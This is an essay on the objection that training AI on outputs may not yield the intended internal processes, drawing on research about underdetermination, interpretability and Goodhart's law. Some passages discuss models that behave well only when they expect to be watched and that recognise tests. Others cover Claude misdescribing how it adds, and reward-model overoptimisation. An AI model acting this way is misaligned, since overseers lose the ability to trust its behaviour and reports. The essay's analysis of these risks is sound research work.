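# Training AI on desired behaviour rather than on the processes that produce it: the Goodhart objection

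## What training on behaviour means and what it leaves open

Most AI training is behavioural, meaning that the training signal depends only on the model's outputs. Developers give a model a task, compare its output with some standard, and adjust the model so that its next output comes closer. The standard can be a recorded human example, a person's rating or a known correct answer. The model's process is the computation that produces its outputs, including any reasons and goals it may contain. This process affects the signal only through the outputs.

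Critics argue that people who want an AI system to reason well or act decently want a certain kind of process, and that outputs are a measurable proxy for it. A model might produce the desired outputs by some other process, then fail in situations unlike its training data. Critics liken the problem to Goodhart's law, an observation from economics that a measure tends to lose its link with what it measures once people use it as a target.

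### How developers train a language model

A language model is a neural network, a web of simple calculating units joined by connections whose strengths, called weights, can be adjusted. An algorithm changes the weights a little at a time to improve the outputs; engineers do not write the model's rules by hand. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey by more than 100 independent experts, divides training into pre-training and post-training. Post-training includes both copying examples and learning from rewards, so there are three stages in all.

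Pre-training comes first and runs for weeks or months, over billions or trillions of examples. For text, the model is trained to predict the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. Scott Alexander's essay *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* describes how the algorithm feeds the model a stream of tokens, then adjusts its internals so that it would have been more likely to predict the next one. If the text so far reads "three plus three is", the model gives a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and the update raises the probability of whichever token the writer put next, usually "six". Pre-training produces a base model, which has absorbed a great deal of information but is not yet an assistant.

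The next stage is supervised fine-tuning, in which developers train the base model further on chosen examples. To make an assistant, they use demonstrations, which are recorded examples of the behaviour they want, such as a request and a skilled person's written reply. *Learning from imitation*, a chapter from the Centre pour la Sécurité de l'IA, classes this as imitation learning, which means training a model to act as a demonstrator acts. The simplest form is behaviour cloning, which the chapter illustrates with a car. Sensors record the surroundings, the wheel movements and the gear changes while a person drives. Developers then use these recordings to train a model to predict the driver's action in each situation. The aim is to reproduce the behaviour as closely as possible, whatever the driver's goals may have been.

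In reinforcement learning, the last stage, the model produces outputs and gets positive feedback for desirable ones and negative feedback for the rest. The feedback may come from human preferences. People cannot rate every reply, so developers commonly train a second model, called a reward model, to predict the ratings, and use its scores instead. For mathematics and code, developers can check the answers and reward the correct ones.

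In the first two stages, the score depends on the probability the model gave to the recorded token, and in the last it is a rating or a check of what the model produced. Two models that work differently but have identical outputs therefore get identical scores. Training does act on the model's internals, since the algorithm works out how each weight contributed to the score and changes it accordingly. Developers can also add terms that depend on the weights, such as a penalty on large ones, but that kind of penalty does not distinguish sound reasoning from unsound. Developers typically alternate post-training with tests until the model meets their specifications, but this doesn't obviously help, because a test that grades answers, like a reward that grades answers, can't distinguish between models that reach the same answers in different ways.

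Some researchers train the model to copy more than the demonstrator's actions. In procedure cloning, which *Learning from imitation* also covers, the model predicts the demonstrator's intermediate computations, including the branches and backtracking of a search, before it predicts the final action. This helped models handle test environments whose layouts differed from those in training. But someone first has to record the steps in a usable form, which is easier when the demonstrator is a search algorithm than when it is a person. The recorded steps then become further outputs for the model to match.

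### Measuring the match

Behaviour cloning needs a number for how badly the model matches its demonstrator. The usual choice, called the loss, is the average negative log-probability of the demonstrator's action:

L = −(1/N) Σ log p(aᵢ | sᵢ)

N is the number of recorded pairs, sᵢ is the situation in pair i, aᵢ is what the demonstrator did there, and p(aᵢ | sᵢ) is the probability that the model gave to that action. Training reduces the loss, L. Suppose a data set holds three moments of driving, and the model gave the driver's choices probabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1. With natural logarithms the terms are 0.11, 0.69 and 2.30, and the loss is their average, about 1.03. Most of the loss comes from the action to which the model gave a probability of 0.1. For a language model, the situation is the text so far and the action is the next token, so pre-training minimises the same formula, and the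 demonstrators are all the people who wrote the text.

KL divergence measures how far one whole probability distribution is from another. If P holds the demonstrator's probabilities and Q the model's, then

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(a) log( P(a) / Q(a) )

which is zero when the two are the same and positive otherwise. Take a driver who brakes at an amber light 80 per cent of the time and drives on the other 20, and a model that gives each action 50 per cent. The divergence is 0.8 × log(0.8/0.5) + 0.2 × log(0.2/0.5), or 0.376 − 0.183, about 0.19. (The order matters: swapping driver and model gives 0.22.)

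Over a very long record of this driver at amber lights, the model's loss would settle at 0.69. Of that, 0.50 comes from the driver's unpredictability, which no model can remove, and the other 0.19 is the KL divergence. Reducing the loss to its minimum therefore means reducing the divergence to zero.

But both figures are averages over the situations in the data. If the data contains no icy roads, the model's behaviour on ice affects neither figure, and a model with zero divergence could do anything there.

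### Three programs that add

Suppose somebody wants a program that adds two numbers, and they test candidates on all 10,000 ordered pairs of whole numbers from 0 to 99. One candidate is a table that stores all 10,000 answers. Another adds digit by digit and carries, as children learn to do at school. A third, a switching program, adds correctly when both numbers are below 100 and otherwise returns 7.

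For 47 + 38, the table program looks up the pair and returns 85. The carrying program adds 7 and 8 to get 15, writes 5, carries 1, adds 4, 3 and 1 to get 8, and returns 85. The switching program checks that both numbers are below 100, adds them and returns 85. The three programs agree on all 10,000 pairs of numbers below 100, so no test on those pairs can tell them apart by their answers, and the KL divergence between any two of them on those questions is zero. For 147 + 38, the table program has no entry, the carrying program returns 185, and the switching program returns 7.

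Machine learning developers usually hold back some examples for testing. This catches pure memorising, because a table built from 3,000 pairs fails when tested on the other 7,000. It does not catch the switching program, because the held-back examples come from the same range as the training examples.

In ordinary software, a programmer could settle the matter by reading the code, but trained networks are harder to interpret. *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists poor understanding of models' inner workings among the obstacles to managing their risks.

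None of this tells us which program training would produce. The carrying program needs far less storage than the table, and the switching program has an extra rule that the data never call for, so a training method that leaned towards simple solutions would probably land on carrying. Alexander makes a similar point about people: children learn to add partly because only the mechanism of addition correctly predicted what the teacher would say after "three plus three is". (Alexander admits that this is an oversimplification.)

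### The objection in steps

Laid out as an argument, the objection runs:

1. What people want from an AI system is, at least in part, a certain process.
2. Behavioural training measures only outputs.
3. Several different processes fit the outputs in the training data equally well. This condition is called underdetermination.
4. Some of those processes give different outputs out of distribution, that is, in situations unlike those the training data covered.
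5. So a model can do perfectly in training and still have the wrong process, and the error may show only when the situation changes.

The adding programs establish only what can happen. Showing that it probably will happen requires a further premise about which processes training tends to find. Defenders of behavioural training mostly dispute this step. They argue that predicting behaviour well enough requires modelling its causes, or that an exact imitation leaves no difference to exploit.

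The claim that people want a process is also open to question. The table program works well for a till in a shop where no price reaches 100. The claim is stronger where nobody can list the situations in advance, and at least one developer, Anthropic, accepts it outright. *Claude's Constitution*, by Askell and Carlsmith, sets out how Anthropic wants its Claude models to behave and why. They want Claude to refuse to do plainly wrong things because of "internalized good values", and not just because Anthropic approves of the refusal. They argue, much as in the fourth step above, that values merely imposed by others are likely to be brittle and can crack under pressure.

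Goodhart's law comes from central banking. In the early 1970s central banks tried to control inflation by steering the money supply, and each tended to target whichever measure of money had tracked incomes most steadily. *Goodhart's law* (2018), an unsigned repost of what is evidently the economist Charles Goodhart's own account, reports that many of these relationships had broken down by 1975, and that the breakdown seemed most extreme for the measures the banks had chosen. McIntyre (2000) gives the standard explanation that financial institutions can easily devise new types of asset. Goodhart made the remark in a paper for a conference in Sydney in July 1975, which a Reserve Bank of Australia bibliography identifies as the first reference to the law. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) gives the wording as "any observed statistical regularity will tend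 to collapse" once somebody puts pressure on it "for control purposes". Goodhart intended it as a throwaway line about monetary policy. The version most people know dates from 1997, when the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, writing about audit in British universities, wrote that "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure" (quoted in FORRT's glossary entry *Goodhart's Law*). Manheim and Garrabrant define a Goodhart effect as a collapse, under optimisation, of the statistical relationship between a goal and its proxy, and they distinguish four ways this can happen. In behavioural training the process would be the goal and the outputs would be the proxy.

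### Ability, understanding and motives

People who raise the objection do not all have the same worry in mind, and evidence that settles one version can leave another untouched.

Some worry that the model has copied the demonstrator's answers without the knowledge or skill behind them, as the table program has, and so fails on new cases. *Learning from imitation* gives the example of human demonstrators in conversation, who seldom ask about common sense because they already know the answers. A cloned model copies their low rate of asking but lacks their background knowledge. It makes up facts to match human performance with less information, and presents them as confidently as everything else. The chapter names GPT-2 and GPT-3, both older models, among those with this fault, but *International AI Safety Report 2026* still counts fabricated information among the failures of current systems.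 Conversely, a model that finds patterns the demonstrator missed will not use them, because training rewards it for matching the demonstrator. Of the worries, this is the easiest to check, since researchers can test for the ability by giving the model new tasks.

A critic might grant that a model answers correctly everywhere and still call it a "stochastic parrot" that understands nothing and merely strings words together by statistical likelihood. Alexander replies that critics who say this confuse the task that shaped a system with what goes on inside it. Evolution shaped human brains for survival and reproduction, yet a person working on a mathematics problem isn't thinking about reproduction. An Anthropic team studied how Claude predicts where a line of text will break, which is a next-token task. They found that the model represents the quantities involved as coiled curves in a six-dimensional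 space and rotates the curves to compare them, a method that would be hard to guess from the training task.

This is a good answer to the parrot charge, but it is much less help to someone who wants the model to use a particular process. If the task does not determine what goes on inside the model, it does not guarantee the wanted process either. Alexander's own comparison includes a monk who takes a vow of celibacy even though evolution optimised his brain for reproduction, in conditions very different from those he lives in.

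A model could also have the ability and the understanding but lack good motives. A similar problem arises in inverse reinforcement learning, which tries to infer from behaviour what reward a demonstrator is pursuing. *Learning from imitation* points out that many reward functions fit most behaviour. A function that gives zero reward to everything always fits, because it makes any behaviour optimal. Similarly, a run of honest answers is consistent with either a commitment to honesty or a wish for approval.

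Askell and Carlsmith describe how training might instil the wrong motive. Suppose Anthropic taught Claude always to recommend professional help when emotional topics come up, even in the unusual cases where this doesn't help the person. Although every output in training would comply with the rule, Claude might generalise from it to being the kind of entity that cares more about covering itself than about the person it is talking to.

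Motives are the hardest of these to test. A model that wants to look good will behave well wherever it expects people to look, much as the switching program adds correctly wherever the tester checks. To expose it, a tester needs a situation where looking good and being good require different actions, and where the model does not recognise the test. Such situations are getting harder to build. *International AI Safety Report 2026* states that models now distinguish test settings from real use more often.

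## How the same behaviour can come from different workings

The three adding programs gave identical answers by different processes, but a programmer would have to write each one deliberately. The objection depends on which process training produces when nobody writes the program. Researchers have studied this by training the same model many times and comparing the copies on unusual inputs, and by examining how networks compute internally.

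### What the data leave open

Take a network of fixed design. Each setting of its weights gives a function f from situations to outputs. If the training examples come from a distribution P, the risk of f is its average loss over P:

R(f) = E[ ℓ( f(X), Y ) ]

A function's risk is the average penalty for the gap between its output and the wanted output, across situations drawn from a given distribution. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified if it could return many functions with about the same, near-minimal risk. More examples from that distribution can't separate these functions, so something other than the data has to determine which one the developer gets.

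A model with two weights can fit the same training data in different ways. Suppose it outputs w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, x₁ and x₂ happen to be equal in every training example, and the right answer is that same number. Any two weights that add up to 1 then give zero loss, however many examples there are. Both weights affect the output equally on this data, so gradient descent, the usual training algorithm, changes them by the same amount and the difference between them stays fixed. Weights that start at 0 and 0 end at 0.5 and 0.5, while weights that start at 3 and 0 end at 2 and −1. On a new input with x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0, the first model outputs 0.5 and the second outputs 2.

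In this case the starting weights determined the result. In practice they may be random or come from earlier training. A small penalty on large weights would instead have pushed both to about 0.5 from any start, and a model without w₂ could only have ended with w₁ = 1. So the architecture (the network's design), the optimiser (the algorithm that changes the weights) and earlier training all affect which function the model learns, often without anybody intending it.

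The problem also arises outside neural networks, for example when psychologists infer a person's thinking from behaviour. D'Amour and colleagues simulate an epidemic with a standard model that has two unknowns: β, the rate at which an infected person infects others, and D, the number of days that person stays infectious. Early on, cases grow at the rate β − 1/D, so case counts can be used to estimate only that difference. A growth rate of 0.2 a day fits both β = 1.2 with D = 1 and β = 0.25 with D = 20. But under the model's equations, about 1.5 per cent of the population is infected at the peak with the first pair of values, and about 48 per cent with the second.

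D'Amour and colleagues tested neural networks with what they call stress tests, which use inputs that differ from the training data in some chosen way. They trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, on the same photographs, changing only the random seed, the number that sets the chance elements of training. On ordinary photographs the copies scored 75.9 per cent on average, with a standard deviation of 0.11 points. On heavily pixelated versions they scored 19.7 per cent, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. The spread grew some twentyfold, whereas difficulty alone should have lowered every copy's score by about the same amount. The small differences in ordinary scores did little to predict which copies would do best on the pixelated photographs.

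This differs from the better-known failure in which the data favour a shortcut. D'Amour and colleagues mention a skin-cancer classifier that relied on the ink marks doctors had drawn around suspicious lesions. The ink predicted the diagnosis, so any well-trained copy of the classifier would use it. Nothing comparable in the data explains why the ResNet-50 copies differed.

The tests are old and the classifiers small by current standards. D'Amour and colleagues repeated the tests on a larger model with far more pre-training data, which scored 55.5 per cent on the pixelated photographs. But on photographs with reduced contrast, its copies still varied about twenty times as much as on ordinary ones. A more serious limit is that models with equal scores can behave differently. Two ResNet-50 copies disagreed on about 16 per cent of the ordinary photographs, so their outputs differed even without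 the stress tests. Showing that two models produce the same outputs through different workings requires a task small enough to check completely.

### Adding round a clock

In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained small networks to add whole numbers from 0 to 58, wrapping round at 59 as hours wrap round at 12. The networks were transformers, the design behind current language models. A transformer has attention layers, which move information between tokens, and other layers that process the information at each token separately.

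Many of the networks learned to place the numbers around a circle, like hours on a clock face. Some then used what Zhong and colleagues call the Clock algorithm, which adds the two angles. On an ordinary clock, 10 is at 300 degrees and 3 is at 90. The total is 390 degrees, the same direction as 30 degrees, or 1 o'clock. To add angles using coordinates, the network has to multiply numbers together, and attention makes that possible.

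Other networks used the Pizza algorithm, which finds the midpoint between the two positions. For 1 and 3 the midpoint lies towards 2 o'clock. For 8 and 8, which also make 4 on a clock, it lies at 8 o'clock, on the opposite side. All pairs with the same answer have midpoints on one line through the centre, so the network only has to find which line the midpoint is on. This needs absolute values but no multiplication. A single circle doesn't work for numbers on opposite sides of the clock, such as 1 and 7, because their midpoint is the centre, which lies on every line. The networks therefore combined several circles with different spacings.

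The algorithms leave different traces in the score that a network gives to each candidate answer c for the inputs a and b:

Clock: cos( w(a + b − c) )

Pizza: |cos( w(a − b)/2 )| × cos( w(a + b − c) )

Here w sets the spacing of the numbers round the circle. Both scores are highest when c is the right answer, but the Pizza score shrinks when a and b are far apart on the circle. Zhong and colleagues fixed the attention in one network at a constant. In that network, the Pizza formula accounted for about 99 per cent of the variation in the scores from a single circle, while the Clock formula accounted for about 75 per cent. An ordinary transformer showed the Clock pattern.

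The researchers then trained many networks with attention strengths ranging from none to full. Networks with weak attention mostly learned Pizza, networks with strong attention mostly learned Clock, and the change between them was sharp. Wider networks needed stronger attention before Clock took over. Every network in this comparison answered all the validation questions correctly. Only about a third of the successful one-layer networks arranged the numbers in circles, and the rest used lines or more complicated curves.

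So training does find different processes for the same task, and a design choice with no visible effect on accuracy can decide which. The experiment gives less support to the rest of the objection. There are only 3,481 pairs of numbers, and a network that gets them all right has no unfamiliar sums left to fail on. Someone who wants only the answers has no reason to prefer Clock to Pizza. (Someone who also uses the network's confidence might, since Pizza is less sure of some pairs.)

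### How Claude adds 36 and 59

Similar studies of large language models are harder. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues examined Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in 2024, in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025). They built a replacement model that approximately reproduces Claude's internal activity using 30 million components, called features, many of which respond to something a person can name. For each prompt, they traced which features activated which others. They then suppressed or swapped features in Claude itself to see whether the output changed as they expected from the trace.

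When Claude adds 36 and 59, it runs two calculations in parallel. One roughly estimates the sum, with features for numbers near 36 and near 60 activating a feature for sums near 92. The other finds the exact last digit, with a feature for adding a number ending in 6 to a number ending in 9 activating a feature for sums ending in 5. Claude answers 95, the number ending in 5 that is nearest to 92.

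When Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude how it had got the answer, it said it had added 6 and 9 to make 15, carried the 1, and then added the tens. They traced how it produced the 95 in that conversation and found the same features as before, with no carrying. In their account, Claude learned to explain sums by imitating explanations in its training text, but learned to do sums through a separate process of adjustment. The example fits the objection because Claude's description of its process is itself an output that matches what people write. Training Claude on more human explanations of addition could make its account sound more like a teacher's without changing how it adds.

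Claude uses this method for more than one type of question. The feature for adding a 6 and a 9 was also active when Claude read tables of astronomical observations, where it helped predict the minute at which a measurement would end. It was active again when Claude had to predict the year, 1995, in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. Replacing it with the feature for adding a 9 and a 9 changed the prediction to 1998. A model that had only stored sums as text would not need the same adding component in all these places.

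Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they chose their case studies from these successes. They present the cases as proof that such mechanisms exist, without estimating how common they are. Other models may add numbers differently. Goodfire's *a geometric calculator* describes a circuit that computes 6 + 8 by finding the remainders after division by 2, 5, 10 and other numbers, all in parallel on circles.

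### Predicting orbits without Newton's law

Physics is a harder test than addition, which has a small, closed set of answers, because somebody who understands the forces behind an orbit can use them on other problems. Johannes Kepler found that planets move in ellipses, which was enough to predict their positions. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses by a force proportional to the product of the two masses and inversely proportional to the square of the distance between them. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) asked whether a model that learns to predict orbits also arrives at Newton's law.

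Researchers simulated 10 million sequences of planets orbiting suns, about 20 billion tokens in all, and trained a transformer with 109 million weights to predict the planets' next positions. On solar systems it had not seen, its predictions explained more than 99.99 per cent of the variation in position.

The researchers then fine-tuned the model to output the force on a planet at each moment, giving it 1 per cent of the true forces in our solar system as examples. This should have been easy if the model already worked with Newtonian quantities, because a short formula gives the force from them. Its predicted forces were poor. They next fine-tuned it on the size of the force in 10,000 solar systems and applied symbolic regression, a method that searches for the formula that best fits a set of numbers. They did this separately for five samples of solar systems and got five different formulas,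 all wrong. Some left out distance. A comparison model that received the true masses, positions and velocities yielded Newton's law every time.

Vafa and colleagues used a broader version of the test to measure the model's inductive bias, its tendency to extend a few examples in one way rather than another. They made 100 small data sets in which the output was a simple function of the Newtonian quantities, and fine-tuned the model on each. A model that relied on Newtonian mechanics would give related predictions for orbits in similar states. This model often gave different predictions for orbits in similar states, and it also often gave similar predictions when the states were very different.

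The force test may be harder than it looks. A planet's orbit barely depends on its own mass, since a pebble with the Earth's position and speed would follow the same path around the Sun. But the force on the planet does depend on its mass, so positions alone may not be enough to predict it. The comparison model didn't have this problem because it was given the masses. Still, missing masses would not explain formulas that leave out distance, because the data included all the positions.

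Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation for that in *From Kepler to Newton*. Vafa and colleagues had cut each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and made each interval a separate token. At the start of training, the model represented neighbouring intervals as no more alike than distant ones, so it had to learn the layout of space from scratch. Liu and colleagues found only a blurred version of position in the released model, and a model can't calculate accurate distances or forces without accurate positions. Using fewer intervals or more data improved the learned layout. Giving the model plain coordinates removed the need to learn it, but Liu and colleagues then had to add noise during training to stop small errors from building up.

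Even with this repaired, Newton's law did not appear. Changing the context length, the number of past positions the model can use, made the difference. In Newton's mechanics the next position depends only on the last two, if the time steps are short. When Liu and colleagues limited the model to two positions, they could read the force from its internal activity almost perfectly (R² about 0.999, where 1 is perfect). When they allowed 100 positions, they could read the force less accurately (about 0.9), but they could now read the dimensions of the ellipse (about 0.998). The model with the longer context had apparently learned to fit an ellipse to the past positions and continue it, as Kepler did.

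This weakens the claim that transformers can't find the law, but I think it strengthens the point about underdetermination, because transformers trained on the same kind of data learned either a Keplerian or a Newtonian model depending on one setting.

The longer context also gave more accurate predictions, so a developer who judged the models by prediction error would have picked the one that fits ellipses. Ellipses correctly describe a single planet circling a sun, but they fail where several bodies pull strongly on one another. Liu and colleagues speculate that only the Newtonian model would work in truly unfamiliar cases.

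### Two networks that draw the same skull

*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compares two networks that give the same output for every input they can receive. Each network takes the coordinates of a pixel and returns its colour, so running it over all the pixels draws a picture of a skull. One came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures over many generations by choosing the ones they liked. To make the other, Kumar and colleagues took a network of the same design with random weights and trained it by gradient descent to reproduce the skull pixel by pixel.

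The two networks produce pictures that look the same, but they compute them differently. Each neuron gives a value for every pixel, so Kumar and colleagues could draw what each one computes. In the Picbreeder network, left-right symmetry appears in the early layers and persists, and separate neurons correspond to features such as the eyes and mouth. In the trained network, the drawings are a patchwork whose left and right sides don't match until the final layer. Kumar and colleagues call this a fractured entangled representation, fractured because the network handles a single idea in several disconnected pieces, and entangled because things that should be separate interfere with one another.

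They then varied one weight at a time. In the Picbreeder network, changing some weights opened the mouth or closed an eye while leaving a recognisable skull. In the trained network, changing any weight only distorted the picture. No test of the original picture could reveal this difference, but it matters once the network is altered, as it is by further training.

The tidy solution was available to gradient descent, because the design was the same and the right weights existed. This is therefore a stronger case than the orbits, where the design had to change, but it is still a toy example. Kumar and colleagues present their claim about large models as a hypothesis. Their behavioural evidence includes GPT-3, a model from 2020, which correctly added 3 pencils, 2 pens and 4 erasers but gave 10 as the total for 3 chickens, 2 ducks and 4 geese. Claude uses the same adding feature in tables and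 citations, which is evidence against the hypothesis.

### Evidence that training finds the underlying structure

The best-known evidence against the objection comes from Othello, a board game in which players place discs and flip their opponent's. *Emergent World Representations* (2022) describes a transformer that learned from lists of moves, without being given the rules or a picture of the board. The paper reports that probes, small programs trained to predict a fact from a network's internal activity, recovered the contents of the board with high accuracy.

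A probe might pick up information that the network never uses, so researchers also edited the network's internal record of the board and watched its moves. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) explains that if changing the record of a square changes the predicted moves to match, the record helps to cause them. The edits did change the moves this way. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) adds that the network labels discs as "mine" or "yours" instead of black or white. Simple probes had done badly until researchers tested for these labels, so researchers should be careful not to conclude too quickly that a process is absent. *Emergent World Beliefs* (2025) reports similar findings for chess.

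These results show that predicting behaviour can lead a model to represent what underlies it, though it is less clear how completely. Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned Othello models to output the whole board and found that the boards were often wrong, yet allowed exactly the right set of legal moves. The models seemed to have recovered little of the board beyond what the training task needed. *MetaOthello* (2026) still describes the broader question of whether such models learn causal structure or surface statistics as debated.

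A more general argument is that different networks come to resemble one another as they improve. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) found that larger vision models and language models are more alike in which items they represent as similar, and suggest that the models are converging on a shared statistical picture of reality. If so, the processes behind good performance could vary much less than the adding programs suggest.

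Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, retested this on 204 pairs of vision and language models, using 1,024 images with matching text. They noticed that some similarity scores rise with model size even when the models have no real similarity. Wide networks score higher by chance, and deep ones have more pairs of layers to compare, which raises the best match reported. To correct for this, they repeatedly shuffled the images to mismatch them with the text, recalculated the scores, and counted only similarity above what shuffling produced.

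After the correction, most of the evidence for overall convergence disappeared. For one common measure of overall similarity, the correlation with the language model's ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45. Capable models still matched on which items were close together, though not on how far apart items were. If two captions were close together in a language model, the matching images tended to be close together in a vision model, and this tendency still rose with ability, with a correlation near 0.85.

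That agreement is evidence that models share structure in how they arrange information, but the objection is about what they do with it. For example, the Clock and Pizza networks both arrange numbers in a circle but then calculate differently. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) also argues that similarity measures of this kind cannot establish what a representation is about.

### What decides which process training finds

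A standard idealisation in statistics, called minimum description length, helps to organise these results. It gives each candidate process a cost, made up of its total loss on the training data plus the amount of information needed to specify it, and selects the process with the lowest cost. Suppose a substitute takes K fewer units of information to specify than the intended process, but incurs an extra loss of e on a fraction q of the training cases. With N cases, the intended process wins when

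N × q × e > K

If K is 1,000, e is 5 and one case in 10,000 exposes the substitute, the intended process wins once there are more than 2 million cases. If no case exposes the substitute, q is zero and more data of the same kind never helps. If the intended process is simpler, K is negative and it wins even without cases that expose the substitute.

Breadth of data matters because it raises q. A few sums above 100 would expose the switching program, and case counts from later in the epidemic would distinguish short infections from long ones. More single-planet orbits would do little to distinguish Newton's laws from Kepler's, but orbits of heavy planets that disturb one another might. Breadth is the best argument for expecting good processes from large language models, because their training text covers so many situations that a narrow substitute should often go wrong. The argument is weakest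 for situations that are rare in the text or have never occurred.

Differences in simplicity probably explain much of the contrast between Othello and arithmetic. Othello has tens of millions of possible ten-move openings, and keeping track of the board takes far less capacity than storing them. For two-digit sums, a rough estimate combined with a small table of last digits takes little capacity, so carrying has no great advantage. But simplicity depends on the parts a network has available. Pizza is the easier algorithm for a network with little attention, while Clock is easier for one with plenty. The skull example also shows that gradient descent doesn't reliably find the simplest solution a network can hold.

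Limits on a model's size should in principle favour compact processes, because they leave too little room for long lists of special cases. The evidence is mixed. Restricting the orbit model to two positions led it to compute Newton's forces, but that limit worked because it matched the physics, and it made the model's predictions worse. Lindsey and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Haiku shares more of its features between languages than a smaller model does. If tight limits produced general processes, we would expect the smaller model to share more.

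This scheme is harder to apply to motives. Nobody knows whether honesty or a wish for approval takes less information to specify in a neural network. The answer may depend on earlier training, so models fine-tuned on identical data could end up with different values. More data may not help. If raters give lower scores to honest answers that displease them, training penalises honesty, and more such data makes the problem worse.

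## Where the parallel with Goodhart's law holds and where it fails

Goodhart's law applies only once people optimise for a measure, but underdetermination can arise without that. The carrying program and the switching program would agree on every sum below 100 even if nobody had ever chosen a program by its answers. The two problems are easy to confuse, but they have different remedies.

Goodhart's law concerns a wanted quantity, V, and a proxy for it, U. Here V is how far the wanted process is present in a model, and U is how well the model's behaviour scores in training. Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish four kinds of failure in which optimising U breaks its link with V: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial.

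### Four ways to break the link

Regressional failure comes from noise in the score. Suppose U = V + X, where X is noise independent of V and both follow a normal distribution with mean 0. Among candidates that score u, the expected value of V is

E[V | U = u] = u × var(V) / (var(V) + var(X))

If V and the noise each have a variance of 1, a candidate with U = 3 has an expected V of 1.5, and the other 1.5 is expected to be noise. With a noise variance of 4, the expected V would be only 0.6. Manheim and Garrabrant regard this failure as unavoidable wherever the measure is inexact. It is also mild, because a candidate with U = 4 still has a higher expected V than one with U = 3.

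Imitation is subject to Goodhart's law when the record is short, because the model can fit the luck in the record. A driver who brakes at amber lights 80 per cent of the time might brake at only seven of ten recorded lights. On that record, a model that gives braking a 70 per cent probability gets a loss of 0.61, while the driver's true probabilities get 0.64. On a long new record, the model would do worse than the true probabilities, with a loss of 0.53 against 0.50. Testing the model on held-back examples reveals this kind of error.

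But noise is a poor description of the switching program, because its score involves no luck. If 20 of 100 candidate programs carry, 20 switch and 60 make mistakes below 100, keeping only the programs with full marks raises the share that carry from 20 per cent to 50 per cent. Selecting on the score helps up to that point, but it can't raise the share further because the remaining programs all have the same score.

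Extremal failure happens when optimisation pushes the proxy U into a range where its relationship with the goal V changes. A wind gauge, for example, may read too low in winds stronger than it was designed for. An imitation score has no such range at its upper end, because the demonstrator's own behaviour gets the highest possible score.

A related worry is that the link between correct answers and the process behind them may hold for people but fail for networks. A person who correctly answers 10,000 sums can almost certainly add, because hardly anyone would memorise them all, but a network might have room to store the whole table of answers. That failure would come from testing a different kind of candidate, not from optimising for a high score. Similarly, the switching program goes out of range because a user asks it for 147 + 38, not because of optimisation.

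In causal failure, someone raises the proxy without advancing the goal. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of a teacher who changes test scores, which doesn't improve what the students have learned. Of the forms of Goodhart's law, this one is closest to imitation. People who know how to carry digits in addition can use that knowledge both to get the right answer and to describe the method accurately. Training can produce the description directly, as it apparently did in Claude 3.5 Haiku, which described carrying but added the numbers by a different method.

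Even here, the parallel is imperfect. Training a network on sums can't change its answers without changing the computation that produces them, and the easiest computation to learn may be the one the developer wants. Causal failure also requires an intervention, and a developer who compares finished models on fresh questions doesn't alter the models. The results remain informative in a way that the training score may not, but this advantage shrinks if the developer keeps adjusting the training until the test results improve.

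Adversarial failure requires another agent with its own goals. Manheim and Garrabrant retell a possibly untrue story in which British authorities in colonial India paid for dead cobras and people responded by breeding cobras. Goodhart's own case was also adversarial if financial institutions' new assets broke the central banks' measures. A small network learning to add cannot fail this way because it has no goals and cannot respond to anything, but a language model that can reason about how developers score it might.

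### An exact match is the best possible score

Suppose developers reward a model for braking at amber. Its expected reward is its probability of braking, so training pushes that probability towards 100 per cent. If they instead train it to imitate a driver who brakes 80 per cent of the time, the loss is lowest, at 0.50, when the model also brakes 80 per cent of the time. The loss is 0.64 at 95 per cent and infinite at 100 per cent, because the model then gives zero probability to not braking, which the driver sometimes did.

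A reward can keep rising as the model does more of something, well past the amount anyone wanted, but an imitation score gets worse once the model overshoots the demonstrator. This is the main difference between imitation and the cases that made Goodhart's law famous. If the model matches the demonstrator exactly, further training cannot improve that score.

This point applies to the full distribution of the demonstrator's behaviour, so a model trained on a short record can still overfit somewhat. It also assumes that the model can match the demonstrator exactly, which many imitators cannot. Even an exact match guarantees nothing about the process that produces the behaviour, as the three adding programs show.

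### Pushing a reward model too far

Gao, Schulman and Hilton studied the effect of optimising against a learned reward in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). Constant human rating would have cost too much, so they used a large reward model, which they called the gold model, in place of people. They trained smaller reward models on its ratings, optimised a language model against one of them, and tracked the scores that both reward models gave its outputs. The smaller model's score kept rising, while the gold score rose at first and then fell.

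Their simplest method was best-of-n sampling, in which the language model writes n answers and the reward model picks the one it scores highest. The gain in the gold score followed the curve

R = d(α − βd)

where d is the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised model and the original, and α and β are constants that they fitted to the data. Take α = 1 and β = 0.25 as an illustration. The gold score then peaks at d = 2, which corresponds to choosing among about 150 answers. By d = 4, or about 24 million answers, the whole gain has gone. Reinforcement learning gave a slightly different curve, d(α − β log d), which also rises and falls.

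Karwowski and colleagues explained the fall geometrically in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (ICLR 2024). Suppose an assistant has one hour to write a report. A unit of accuracy takes an hour and a unit of polish takes half an hour. The reader wants only accuracy, but the reward is the sum of the two. Training might at first improve both at the same rate, until the report takes the full hour and has two-thirds of a unit of each, for a reward of 1.33. After that, the reward can rise only if polish replaces accuracy. Training ends with two units of polish, no accuracy and a reward of 2.

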